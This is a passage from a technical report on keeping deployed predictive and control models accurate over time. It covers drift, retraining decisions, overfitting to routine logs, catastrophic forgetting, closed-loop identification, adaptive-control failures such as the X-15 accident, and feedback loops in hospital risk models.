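The total error is the square root of the squared lag plus the noise variance. If s = 1 kW and d = 0.01 kW a day, setting L to 0.99 gives a noise error of 0.07 kW and a lag of 0.99 kW, so the total is about 0.99 kW. With L = 0.9, the lag falls to 0.09 kW and the total to about 0.25 kW. Lowering L to 0.8 reduces the lag further but increases the noise error, and the total rises to about 0.34 kW.

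The best of these three settings changes with the drift:

| L | Total error, drift 0.001 kW a day | Total error, drift 0.01 kW a day | Total error, drift 0.1 kW a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.12 kW | 0.99 kW | 9.90 kW |
| 0.9 | 0.23 kW | 0.25 kW | 0.93 kW |
| 0.8 | 0.33 kW | 0.34 kW | 0.52 kW |

The operator has to estimate the drift from the same noisy readings. If the drift is 0.01 kW a day, the averages of two successive 30-day periods should differ by 0.3 kW, but noise alone gives that difference a standard deviation of 0.26 kW. The operator needs about four months of readings to be reasonably sure that there is any drift, and by then the rate may have changed.

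Sudden changes are even harder to track. After a jump of 20 kW, like the one from the server room, an estimate with L = 0.9 takes 22 days to come within 2 kW of the new load. With L = 0.99, it takes about 230 days.

Larger models don't have a single L, but the choice of training data has a similar effect. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes a study of hospital records in which retraining on the full history was more robust than updating on recent data alone. Williams and colleagues also retrained on all earlier records, but they suspect that this under-represented large recent changes. Both could be right, since sudden change calls for a shorter memory than slow drift does.

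Behdin and colleagues recommend developing methods that adjust the learning rate automatically, but they also cite a simple test in which two widely used training algorithms, RMSProp and Adam, were unsuitable for this purpose.

### Choosing when to update

With scheduled retraining, the operator pays for every update whether or not the model needs it. Suppose each retraining of the cooling model costs €1,800, including tests and approval, and the model's errors cost €100 more per month for each month since the last retraining. If the operator retrains every n months, retraining and the added errors together cost an average of 1,800/n + 50n euros a month. That is €750 at three months, €600 at six and €750 at twelve, so the interval doesn't have to be exact.

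This calculation assumes that a model's performance declines steadily. The veterans' model performed at the same level for years and then declined, so updating it on a schedule could have meant several unnecessary updates and still a long wait for the next one when conditions changed.

Retraining triggered by drift avoids some of that waste, but it requires constant monitoring and a sensible threshold. As a rule of thumb for industrial processes, *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) suggests retraining when a warning measure stays above its limit for several periods in a row or when performance falls by a set percentage from a recent baseline. As with the limits at level 3, a recent baseline can miss a gradual decline, so the results at release are a safer reference.

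Changes in the data don't always justify retraining. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli healthcare provider, that predicts hospital admissions. Monitoring detected a shift in the values of one blood test, which a new laboratory kit had caused. The shift could have affected the final scores if the model had relied more on that test. The routing faults at the Mayo Clinic are another reason to find the cause of a change before retraining, as *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends.

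*When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) adds the cost of retraining to the cost of the model's errors and compares retraining rules by the total. The table gives some of its results for predicting whether electricity prices will rise or fall. Each retraining costs 0.9 units in the high-cost case and 0.1 in the low-cost case.

| Rule | Retrainings, expensive case | Total cost, expensive case | Retrainings, cheap case | Total cost, cheap case |
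|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 1.0 | 3.34 | 1.0 | 2.54 |
| Drift detector | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| Forecast of future errors | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Perfect knowledge of future errors | 0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

The drift detector behaved the same way in both cases because it doesn't factor in the cost of retraining. Regol and colleagues' own forecasting rule adjusted to the cost and came closer to the ideal. They note that retraining is expensive in high-stakes settings that require extensive validation. When retraining was expensive, the best decision was never to retrain, even though average accuracy was then 66%, compared with 83% under the best decisions when retraining was cheap.

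Continuous updating avoids the wait for a release but needs constant supervision. In *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers*, Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues (2026) warn that continuous updating can also cause forgetting and unnecessary changes to the controls. They propose monitoring the controller's performance and adapting it only when performance deteriorates. So far they have tested this method on a simulated district heating system.

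A smaller correction is sometimes enough. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* distinguishes level drift, where a model's predictions are generally too high or too low, from structural drift, where the importance of its inputs changes. In Polish intensive-care records from 2010 to 2020, 15 of 37 adjusted associations with death differed between periods, but the fitted model showed only level drift, which a new baseline can correct.

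*Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* proposes a similar remedy for intensive-care models. The hospital keeps the network frozen and fits a simple formula that adjusts its predicted probabilities. It checks the result every quarter and refits the formula only if the error exceeds a preset tolerance. This kind of correction wouldn't restore the veterans' model's score, because that score depends only on how the model ranks patients, and the adjustment leaves the ranking unchanged.

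## How learning from routine operation overfits

Updating a model on logs of routine operation can make it worse, even when every record is accurate, because the logs are a poor sample of the situations the model has to handle.

### Narrow coverage

Most records in a plant's log come from ordinary days. Training reduces the average error over the records it uses, so a condition that makes up 5% of the log has little influence on the result. A condition that did not occur during the logged period has no influence, and nothing in the training prevents the model's predictions for it from changing.

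Suppose a control model had an error of 1.0 in every condition when it passed its tests. The provider then retrains it on recent operational data:

| Condition | Share of the time | Error, validated version | Error after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Rare | 5% | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Average over all conditions | | 1.0 | 0.87 |
| Test month without rare conditions | | 1.0 | 0.6 |

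The average error is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 6.0 = 0.87, a fall of 13%, even though the error in rare conditions is now six times as large. That error could rise to 8.6 before the average returned to 1.0. If the test month contains no rare conditions, the provider sees only the 0.6 and has good reason to release the update.

Even very small models can overfit to routine operation. In *House Thermal Model Estimation*, Shankar, Gaikwad and Dubey (2025) simulated a house for a year with its thermostat fixed at 22 °C. They fitted models with only five or seven parameters to 21 days from each season, then ran them for 30 days in every season with the thermostat at 18, 22 and 26 °C. The accuracy of the models' electricity use predictions depended strongly on the thermostat setting, which had never varied in the training data. Fitting to more than 21 days did not significantly improve the models, presumably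 because the extra days were similar to the first 21.

A controller that does its job well can narrow the data further. *Autonomous Neural Adaptive Control as a Self-Consistent Transfer Operator* (2026) notes that successful regulation can reduce excitation, the variation in control inputs that reveals their effects.

The simplest defence is again to divide the test set by condition, this time with a separate error limit for each part. A limit of 1.2 in every condition would have stopped the update in the table. *Thermal-GEMs* (2026), which adapts general building models to individual buildings, splits the year into four seasons. For each season, it trains on two weeks to two and a half months of data and tests on a later three-month period. But its final error is an average over the four seasons, which could still hide a large error in one of them. *Replay on Demand* (2026), a study of language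 models, scores losses separately for four groups of capabilities so that a gain in one can't cancel a loss in another.

Dividing a test set into groups covers only the conditions that somebody thought to separate. Sorting the cooling plant's records by outdoor temperature, for example, would miss a fault that appears only when one chiller is out of service. Some groups will also contain very few records.

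The provider can also give rare records more weight, in training or in the final score. In the example, raising the weight of rare conditions in the score from 5% to just over 7.4% is enough to reverse the decision in favor of the validated version. Weighting is riskier in training. If all the month's hot weather fell on one afternoon, a twentyfold weight makes the model fit everything about that afternoon more closely, including passing clouds and open doors.

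### Records that repeat one another

A month of one-minute readings contains 43,200 records, which sounds like plenty. But a building warms and cools slowly, so each reading is almost a copy of the one before. Suppose the correlation between neighbouring readings, ρ, is 0.99, and that it fades by the same factor with each further minute (0.99² after two minutes, 0.99³ after three). The number of independent readings that would carry as much information about the mean is then approximately:

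effective number = n × (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) = 43,200 × 0.01/1.99 ≈ 217

The formula, which *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) credits to a 1983 paper by Chelton, comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent readings divides the variance by n. If each reading is correlated with its neighbours on both sides, the result is multiplied by 1 + 2(ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …). This factor equals (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), which is 199 here, so the 43,200 readings are equivalent to 43,200/199, or about 217, independent ones.

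If the readings have a standard deviation of 6 kW, an engineer who treats all 43,200 as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.03 kW for the monthly mean. The actual standard error is about 0.4 kW, 14 times as large.

Logging more often doesn't help. For the cooling plant's 8,640 five-minute records, the correlation between neighbours is 0.99⁵, or 0.951, and the formula again gives 217. Each record is worth more when the correlation is weaker. *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) calculates that 3,000 records with a correlation of 0.2 are worth as much as 18,000 with a correlation of 0.8.

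Even 217 may be too high, because the formula assumes that the process doesn't change during the month and that correlation fades steadily, whereas a building's temperatures follow a daily cycle. *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025), written for fluid simulations, gives a more general version that adds up the estimated correlation at every time gap. The figure of 217 also applies only to estimating the mean. A month with one hot afternoon provides closer to a single observation of the plant's behaviour in extreme heat, however many readings the sensors took that day.

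A large log encourages overfitting because it makes a flexible model look safe. A network with 2,000 parameters seems to have enough data with 43,200 records, but too little with 217. Careless testing can also hide the problem. If an engineer shuffles the log before dividing it, the 14:01 reading may go into training and the 14:02 reading into the test, and a model that has merely memorised the first will get the second right.

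The remedy is to divide the log into blocks of time and leave a gap between training and test blocks. In this example the correlation drops to about 5% after five hours, so a gap of a day is more than enough to deal with the correlated noise. But a test block from the following week may still share the same weather and the same faulty sensor with the training data. Dividing the log also adds no information, so to get more, the operator needs data from a longer period or more varied conditions.

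### Local quirks

Some patterns in a log are real but hold for only one sensor, team or site. Suppose the cooling plant's outdoor sensor starts to read 2 °C too high. At a true 24 °C the load is 140 kW and the sensor shows 26 °C, so a model that learns from the log will associate 26 °C with 140 kW. Its predictions are accurate until a technician replaces the sensor. At the same true temperature, the new sensor shows 24 °C and the model predicts 120 kW, 20 kW too low. Testing the model on held-out records from the same log would not reveal the problem, because the sensor was wrong in those as well.

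A model can overfit to people's habits in the same way. If the evening caretaker opens the loading doors at six every day, a model with the time among its inputs can learn that the load rises at six, and will keep predicting the rise after someone else takes over the shift. *Adapting to Change* tested something like this by giving eight simulated houses new occupants in the third year. Models trained only on their own house's records got much worse, while models that had started from a general model of 450 buildings mostly recovered at the next monthly update. Part of the difference may come from how the experiment split its data, which delayed adding new records to the training set, but the models that got much worse had also each learned from only one household's habits.

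The same problem arises when a model moves to different equipment. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the example of an image model that inspects one type of metal weld. Whether it can inspect another type in a different environment depends heavily on the data used to develop it. They also list hardware differences among the reasons a system performs differently in service than in tests.

Starting from a model trained on many sites dilutes the quirks of each, but the general building model still did worse on well-insulated houses, which were at the edge of its training data. Some quirks are also worth learning. If a valve in one plant sticks, the local model should reflect that, but the models for the provider's other forty-nine plants shouldn't. One option is to confine site corrections to a few separate parameters, so that a technician who replaces a sensor can reset those and leave the rest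 of the model alone. This works only for quirks that a few parameters can describe, and only if someone remembers to reset them.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Training on new data can also damage skills the model already had, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Predictions for different conditions share parameters, so changing those parameters to fit one condition alters the predictions for others, as with the slope of the straight-line model.

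For a larger model, the calculation uses gradients. A gradient is a list with one number per parameter, which gives how fast the error grows as that parameter increases. Each training step moves the parameters a little way against the gradient of the error on the new data. The effect on the error for old data is approximately:

change in old error ≈ −(step size) × (old gradient · new gradient)

The dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the results. A step that reduces error on the new data also reduces error on the old data if the total is positive, but increases it if the total is negative. Ordinary training never calculates the gradient on the old data, so it takes both kinds of step.

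*Monitoring multimode processes* (2020) describes the same effect in industrial monitoring with principal component analysis, a much simpler statistical method. When engineers fit the model to a plant's new operating mode, the new data can overwrite the features of earlier modes, and performance drops abruptly.

Neural networks can lose almost all of an earlier skill when they learn a new one. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a small network to add three-digit numbers, then to reverse digits, sort them and add modulo 1,000. With standard training, each new task erased the network's ability to do the earlier ones. *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* (2026) measured forgetting in a simulated robot. The robot's model predicts what the camera will show and, more importantly for control, chooses the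 actions to produce a given movement. After training on one new task, the model kept only 8% of its earlier success at choosing actions.

Larger language models tend to forget less at a time. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), training one model on a series of tasks lowered its performance on the earlier ones by 18.5 percentage points. Most of the drop came from a single step, when training on medical exam questions cut its score on school mathematics by 32.5 points. Selecting the training samples carefully reduced the overall drop to 4.3 points. *Thomson* (2026) describes forgetting in today's large models as a gradual loss of particular capabilities, which is harder to detect than a collapse. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) say that current language models stay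 largely static after release because of forgetting, and warn that continual learning could accidentally undo safety training.

A model that can no longer perform a skill may still have it stored. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites experiments in which a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, brought the skill back. Such losses may be easier to repair, but until the skill is restored, a controller that can't use it is no safer than one that has lost it completely.

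Buildings seem to be an easier case. In *Adapting to Change*, a model updated each month on only that month's data had an error of 0.084 °C in the fifth year, compared with 0.110 °C for a model that was never updated. But each update was tested only on the following month, so a model updated in January was not tested on July conditions until it had been updated several more times. The results therefore give little evidence of how the model would perform in an unusually hot week in February.

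### Replaying old data

Replay mixes old examples into each update, so that training has to keep the old error down too:

total error = error on new data + λ × error on old data

The number λ sets how much the old data counts. In *Adapting to Change*, the best of the methods that need little computation added records from the same season of the previous year, which reduced the fifth-year error from 0.084 to 0.072 °C.

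A provider that no longer has the old data can sometimes generate a substitute. Marek and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model generate examples of the earlier tasks before each new task, which eliminated forgetting in the arithmetic experiment. With generated replay, the robot model kept over 75% of its earlier success. *Continual Learning for non-stationary regression via Memory-Efficient Replay* (2026) found that synthetic examples also substantially reduced forgetting in models that predict a quantity, as the cooling model does.

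If a model trains on replayed data, that data has to match what the model knew. Marek and colleagues taught a language model to write hardware code while replaying text from another model's training data. Ordinary training on that text caused more forgetting than no replay at all. Using the same text to check for changes in the model's predictions, and penalising those changes, almost eliminated forgetting.

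The replay data also has to cover everything worth keeping. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) points out that somebody must collect samples of every skill at risk. *Growable and Interpretable Neural Control with Online Continual Learning* (2025), on walking robots, cites a 50% drop in performance where the replay data was inadequate. For the cooling plant, a store of randomly chosen records would contain very few hot hours, so the provider should select records by condition instead.

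Even with good replay data, a model with no spare capacity can't learn something new without getting worse at something else. Marek and colleagues taught Spanish to two small language models that had learned English. One had trained on 20 tokens (pieces of text) per parameter and learned Spanish without getting worse at English. The other had trained on 17,000 per parameter and could improve in one language only by getting worse at the other.

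A further limit is that old data can stop being accurate, as it did when the server room opened. This matters most in plants. In *Adapting to Change*, after simulated houses got new insulation, discarding the earlier records improved predictions, especially in winter. So the operator has to know which records describe conditions that may return and which describe the building before a permanent change.

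### Penalising changes to the parameters

A provider can also try to protect old skills without keeping much old data. Elastic weight consolidation estimates how much each parameter mattered for earlier data and penalises changes accordingly:

total error = error on new data + λ × sum of [importance × (new value − old value)²]

In *Adapting to Change*, this method gave a fifth-year error of 0.080 °C, which was lower than the error from learning from new data alone but higher than the error from replaying the previous year's season.

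The weakness of the approach is that the size of a change is a poor predictor of its effect. *What to Preserve, Where to Adapt* (2026) trained an image model on one set of gynaecological scans and then on another, and varied which parts of the network could change. In three versions the average parameter change was almost the same, between 0.0044 and 0.0049, but forgetting ranged from about zero to 0.64. Importance weights are meant to deal with this, but they are estimated from the old data, so a condition that was rare in that data will have little influence on them.

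Parameter change doesn't work as a warning sign of forgetting either. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) tracked several measures of parameter change, as well as error on the new task, while fine-tuning language models. Neither parameter change nor new-task error distinguished the training runs that caused catastrophic forgetting from those that didn't. Training only a small added set of parameters also doesn't reliably prevent forgetting. In one of Marek and colleagues' comparisons, models trained this way learned less and forgot more than fully fine-tuned models.

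Choosing the training settings with earlier skills in mind did help. Joshi and colleagues compared two versions of a model that had learned to use software tools. The version trained with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on earlier skills, so an engineer who looked only at the new task would have chosen the other version.

One suggestion is to set a limit on forgetting and then pick the version of the model that learns most within it. Sometimes the limit barely reduces learning, but on bar exam questions a 2-point limit cut the gain from 23.3 points to 7.3. With a 3-point limit, ordinary fine-tuning still gained only 7.3 points, while training the model on its own answers gained 18.5.

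Such a limit depends on which old skills the test covers. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, most of the loss was in tasks where the model had to produce something, such as code, worked mathematics or a refusal of a harmful request. Scores on multiple-choice tests stayed comparatively stable, so a provider who used only those would have missed most of the damage. *CapTrack* (2026) finds that most earlier studies of forgetting tested only a small fraction of the capabilities that matter in use. A smaller test can still be enough. Joshi and colleagues made the same choices with three of their nine categories as with all nine, but they had to run the full set once to find out which three were sufficient.

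### Losing the ability to learn

A network that trains for long enough can also get worse at learning new things. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image-recognition networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart. The tasks didn't get harder. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse.

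This differs from forgetting, because the researchers tested each network only on the task it had just learned. It can also happen when conditions stay the same. In a second experiment, a simulated four-legged walker learned on a floor with constant friction. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the walker failed in every attempt. Most of the network's units had gone dormant, which left less of the network for training to change. Behdin and colleagues' motor experiment ran for 250,000 steps, which may have been too short to show such a collapse.

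Several popular training techniques, including the Adam algorithm, made the decline worse. A penalty on large parameter values slowed it, but also kept the walker's values so small that it couldn't settle on a good gait. Dohare and colleagues had more success with continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random starting values.

Monthly updates may never reach this point. *Adapting to Change* found no sign of it after five years, possibly because that is only sixty updates. A provider that starts every retraining from the same validated version avoids the build-up. A controller that learns every five minutes updates the same parameters more than 100,000 times a year. If those parameters belong to a neural network, the provider should periodically test whether the controller can still learn.

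## How a system's own actions distort the data it learns from

Even a controller that forgets nothing and can still learn may go wrong, because its log records its own behaviour as well as that of the system it controls. Suppose an engineer wants to know how strongly a cooling valve affects a room. In an experiment, the engineer would open the valve by different amounts at the same room temperature and compare the results. In normal operation, the controller opens the valve further whenever the room is warmer, so the log has no examples of a warm room with a nearly closed valve. This is a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs shape the data it later learns from.

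Control engineers call estimating a plant's behaviour from such data closed-loop identification, and they often have no alternative. According to *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification* (2024), some plants are unstable without control, and running others without it would be unsafe or too expensive. An operator can't switch off the cooling in an occupied building for a week in July to get better data.

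### Two models that fit the same log

Let x be the gap in °C between a room's temperature and its target, and let u be the controller's adjustment to the heat supply, which is negative when it adds cooling. Every five minutes the room changes as follows:

next x = a·x + b·u + noise

The true values are a = 1.0 and b = 0.5. Left alone, the room keeps whatever gap it has, and each unit of u moves the temperature by 0.5 °C. The validated controller uses the rule u = −0.8x, which gives:

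next x = (1.0 − 0.5 × 0.8)·x + noise = 0.6x + noise

Each step leaves 60% of the gap, so a room that is 1 °C too warm is 0.6 °C too warm after one step and 0.36 °C too warm after two. The room's temperature is stable as long as this coefficient, here 0.6, lies between −1 and 1.

Now the provider tries to estimate a and b from the log. In every record u is exactly −0.8 times x, so the records determine only a − 0.8b, which is 0.6. The values a = 0.7 and b = 0.125 also give 0.6, so they fit every record as well as the true values do, but with them the estimated effect of the cooling is a quarter of its real size.

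This mistake does no harm until somebody designs a new controller with the model. Suppose the provider wants a coefficient of 0, so that a single step removes the whole gap. The required gain, the number by which the controller multiplies x, is a/b. The true values give a gain of 2, but the fitted values give 0.7/0.125 = 5.6. On the real plant the coefficient is then:

1.0 − 0.5 × 5.6 = −1.8

A room that starts 1 °C too warm is 1.8 °C too cold five minutes later, then 3.2 °C too warm, 5.8 °C too cold and 10.5 °C too warm. In a real building the valves would reach their limits first, and the plant would swing between full cooling and none.

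Other models that fit the log equally well lead to very different controllers:

| Fitted a | Fitted b | Gain for a coefficient of 0 | Coefficient on the real plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.125 | 5.6 | −1.8 (unstable) |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 3.2 | −0.6 |
| 1.0 (true) | 0.5 (true) | 2.0 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.3 |

### Why more data doesn't help

Ordinary overfitting shows up on held-out data, as it did with the cubic curve fitted to the cooling load. Here the held-out readings come from the same plant under the same controller, so u is −0.8 times x there too, and the false model scores as well as the true one. Another year of records would give a more precise estimate of the 0.6 but would still leave a and b undetermined. Choosing a simpler model wouldn't help either, since the false model has the same two parameters as the true one.

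The false model is accurate as long as the old controller runs. Anderson's (2005) *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* explains that a model identified from data is valid only for a restricted range of controllers. A level 2 review could miss the problem because the approver would see a perfect score on the held-out test set, which measures accuracy under the controller that the provider is about to replace.

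Real logs are rarely this tidy, because valves stick and operators intervene, and they may then yield a definite but wrong answer. If the sun warms a room and the controller adds cooling, the log shows extra cooling alongside a room that stays warm. A simple fit can suggest that cooling has little effect, and more data makes that wrong answer look more certain. *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019), which estimates how electricity demand responds to small disturbances, warns that the result is biased unless engineers also model the disturbance correctly.

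### Varying the control on purpose

The remedy is more excitation, which the controller provides by adding a small random number e to each adjustment, so that u = −0.8x + e. When the room is 1 °C too warm and e is zero, both models predict 0.6 °C for the next step. If e is 0.2, the true model predicts 0.7 °C and the false one 0.625 °C. Noise hides this 0.075 °C difference in a single record, but not across several hundred.

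Knowing the controller's formula isn't enough. *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* notes that identification is impossible if the feedback is a constant multiple and nothing else disturbs the input, as in the example. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) describes a process with two parameters that an engineer could identify when it ran without feedback, but not when it ran under a controller with an unknown gain. The engineer could identify them again if the gain was known and an outside input varied.

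More excitation gives a faster answer but disturbs the plant more. If e is independent from step to step, the standard error of the estimate of b is approximately:

standard error = (noise) / (size of e × √number of records)

Both sizes are standard deviations. Suppose the noise is 0.2 °C and the provider wants a standard error of 0.05:

| Size of e | Records needed | Time needed | Typical gap from the target temperature |
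|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No number is enough | – | 0.25 °C |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 5.6 days | 0.26 °C |
| 0.2 | 400 | 33 hours | 0.28 °C |
| 0.4 | 100 | 8 hours | 0.35 °C |

With that standard error, the estimate of b will probably fall between 0.4 and 0.6. The provider would then choose a gain between 1.8 and 2.3, and any gain in that range is safe on the real plant.

In an office, the patient option has almost no drawbacks apart from some wear on the valves. Other systems have less tolerance for it. In a simulation in *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025), a robot strayed visibly further from its path when the researchers raised the excitation from 10 to 50 units, and a robot in a crowded workshop might not have the space to do that.

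Some excitation occurs in normal operation, without anyone adding it deliberately. For example, a building that lets its temperature target rise at night varies the control input u for reasons unrelated to the current room temperature. The simulated house in Shankar and colleagues' study had no such variation because its thermostat setting was fixed.

Choosing the variation well is still partly an open problem. The survey *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022) reports that most guarantees for a limited amount of data assume purely random inputs to a plant without feedback. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the dilemma to Feldbaum's 1960 idea of "dual control", in which a controller has to probe the plant to learn about it while being cautious enough to keep it stable. The operator also needs to approve probing separately,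 because permission for a system to learn from its log doesn't include permission to experiment on the building.

### Parameters that drift

Engineers have decades of experience with online learning from adaptive controllers, which retune themselves while they run. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe one of the earliest methods, the MIT rule of 1958, which repeatedly moves a parameter in the direction that shrinks the gap between actual and desired output. Engineers soon found that it could make the controlled system unstable, especially when there was a delay between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter.

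Another danger is parameter drift, in which noise slowly pushes the parameters away from good values although the plant hasn't changed. Suppose the controller for the room raises its gain whenever any gap remains:

new gain = old gain + 0.01 × x²

Without noise, the gap would shrink to zero and the gain would stop rising. Noise keeps the gap from staying at zero, and since a square is never negative, the gain can only go up. The gain starts at 0.8, and the room becomes unstable when the gain reaches 4. With noise of 0.2 °C, that takes about 6,000 steps, or three weeks.

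An operator who monitored only the room temperature would have little warning, because control would look better than at the start for most of the time before it failed. The typical gap from the target falls from 0.25 to 0.20 °C over the first nine days, as the gain passes through its ideal value of 2. The gap returns to 0.25 °C after about eighteen days, and control fails less than three days later. The operator could have seen the problem from the start in a log of the gain.

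The limit may also be lower than the model implies. If chilled water takes one extra step to reach the room and the model omits this delay, the room becomes unstable at a gain of 2 instead of 4, so the gain that looked ideal is too high. Every model has such omissions, which engineers call unmodelled dynamics.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed how serious this was for the adaptive controllers of the time. They analysed existing algorithms on plants with unmodelled fast dynamics and unmeasured disturbances. Two parts of the system of equations governing the errors had infinite gain, meaning that no fixed multiple of the input limits the output. Inputs at particular frequencies, or small persistent disturbances, could therefore destabilise a controller that had been proved stable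 for the simpler plant. When the paper appeared in a journal in 1985, an editor noted that it had already caused years of discussion.

Anderson describes the work as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms, which it didn't do. Anderson and Dehghani, in *Historical, generic and current challenges of adaptive control*, say that engineers now understand these failures and have ways to mitigate them. The two main approaches, according to Annaswamy and Fradkov, are to keep the command signals varied enough or to change the update rule. In the room example, the controller could skip the update whenever the gap is no larger than the usual noise. Limits on the gain would also help. But the designer has to include these remedies, and a general-purpose learning algorithm attached to a plant may have none of them.

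### Bursting

An adaptive controller can also run quietly for a long time, swing wildly for a short while and then calm down again. This is called bursting, and Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, explains it with a plant that has one parameter and a constant push that the model leaves out:

next output = 1.5 × output + push + control

The model has no term for the push, so the controller compensates by learning the wrong parameter value. With a target of 1 and a push of 0.9, the estimate settles at 2.4 instead of 1.5. The output is exactly on target and the model's predictions are correct, so neither reveals the error.

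Whether this state lasts depends on the size of the push. For the learning rate in Åström's example, his equations imply that a push of more than about 0.95 makes it unstable. The output then oscillates with growing swings. During a large swing, the push is small compared with the output, so the controller gets better information and its parameter moves back towards 1.5. The oscillations die down, the parameter slowly rises again, and the cycle repeats.

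Bursts can also start from sensor noise, which adaptation feeds into the controller's parameters. In a simplified model, Åström finds that the output has "fat tails", meaning extreme values are far more common than you would expect from the ordinary spread of readings. With enough noise, the variance is infinite. A calm month of operation is therefore weak evidence that the next will be calm.

### The X-15 accident

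The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew at more than six times the speed of sound. Of the three aircraft, only the X-15-3 had an adaptive autopilot, the MH-96. It broke up on 15 November 1967, killing the pilot. In a 2014 NASA review, *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues call this accident the first and only one in aerospace to kill crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

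The MH-96 continually adjusted its gains, raising them until it detected the oscillations that come before instability and then lowering them. It didn't learn a model of the aircraft. In the 2008 conference paper *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky report that pilots generally rated the aircraft with the MH-96 at least as highly as the two with fixed gains. The MH-96 would be closest to level 4 on the permission scale, because only a few parameters could change.

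The trouble on the last flight began with an electrical disturbance at about 85,000 feet. As the aircraft climbed to 266,000 feet, its heading drifted 15 degrees off course, and on the way down it entered a spin at Mach 5. The pilot recovered from the spin into an upside-down dive. The MH-96 then went into a limit cycle, a steady oscillation that doesn't die out, which prevented him from pulling out of the dive.

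Accounts differ on how much the autopilot was to blame. Dydek and colleagues consider it one of the main causes. They simulated the disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface, and the rebuilt MH-96 could not recover because the aircraft no longer behaved as its designers had assumed. A modern adaptive controller recovered from the same fault, and they claim that all of the programme's roughly 200 flights would have been safe with it.

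In an article on its review, NASA (2015) says only that the control system "contributed". The disturbance came from an experiment on the wing. Its motor arced at high altitude because nobody had tested it for those conditions. Ground staff didn't tell the pilot about the faults they could see, and a modified flight instrument didn't show which mode it was in. Jeb Orr, an engineer who worked on the review, says the limit cycle seemed harmless when people considered the control system alone.

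NASA's account is more convincing on the cause. Dydek and colleagues chose the 80% loss to represent a disturbance whose exact effect is uncertain, and their simulation didn't reproduce the pilot's recovery from the spin. A better autopilot also wouldn't have corrected the misleading instrument. But in both accounts the adaptive system blocked the final recovery, so its part in the accident wasn't trivial. Orr adds that a classical mathematical method predicted the limit cycle, which designers relying only on simulation might have missed.

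NASA remained interested in adaptation after the accident. For its Space Launch System rocket, the agency added an adaptive part to a conventional fixed-gain controller and tested it in 2013 on more than 100 simulated launch paths flown by an F/A-18 jet.

### Predictions that prevent what they predict

In medicine, a prediction can change the outcome that the model will later learn from. Suppose 40% of intensive-care patients with a certain blood result would die without early treatment, compared with 6% of other patients. A model flags the patients with that result, doctors treat them early, and their death rate falls to 6%. Both groups now have the same death rate in the new records, so a model retrained on those records no longer associates the blood result with a higher risk of death. It stops flagging patients with that result, they no longer get early treatment, and their death rate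 returns to 40%.

Every record is accurate, but a successful warning prevents the harm it predicted, so the records contain no evidence that the warning was needed. A hospital with ten times as many patients would reach the same false conclusion with more confidence.

Vaid and colleagues measured how large this effect could be, as ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports. They used data from 130,000 critical care admissions and simulated what would happen if hospitals acted on predictions of death or acute kidney injury in the first five days. They looked at three scenarios:

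| Scenario | Simulated effect |
|---|---|
| A hospital uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses a kidney-injury model, then builds a new model that predicts death | The new model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses both models at the same time | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

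Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly leaves unflagged, so lower specificity means more false alarms. A model that has lost a useful warning sign can still catch most of the patients at risk, but only by flagging many more people. The second scenario is the most awkward for a hospital, because a model can perform worse because of data that a different model has altered. The hospital couldn't detect this from separate permission records for the two models unless each record also listed the other systems in use.

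The admissions are real but the effect of the predictions is simulated, so the percentages depend on how much the researchers assumed warnings would change care. In a hospital where doctors ignored most warnings, both the damage and the benefit of having the model would be smaller.

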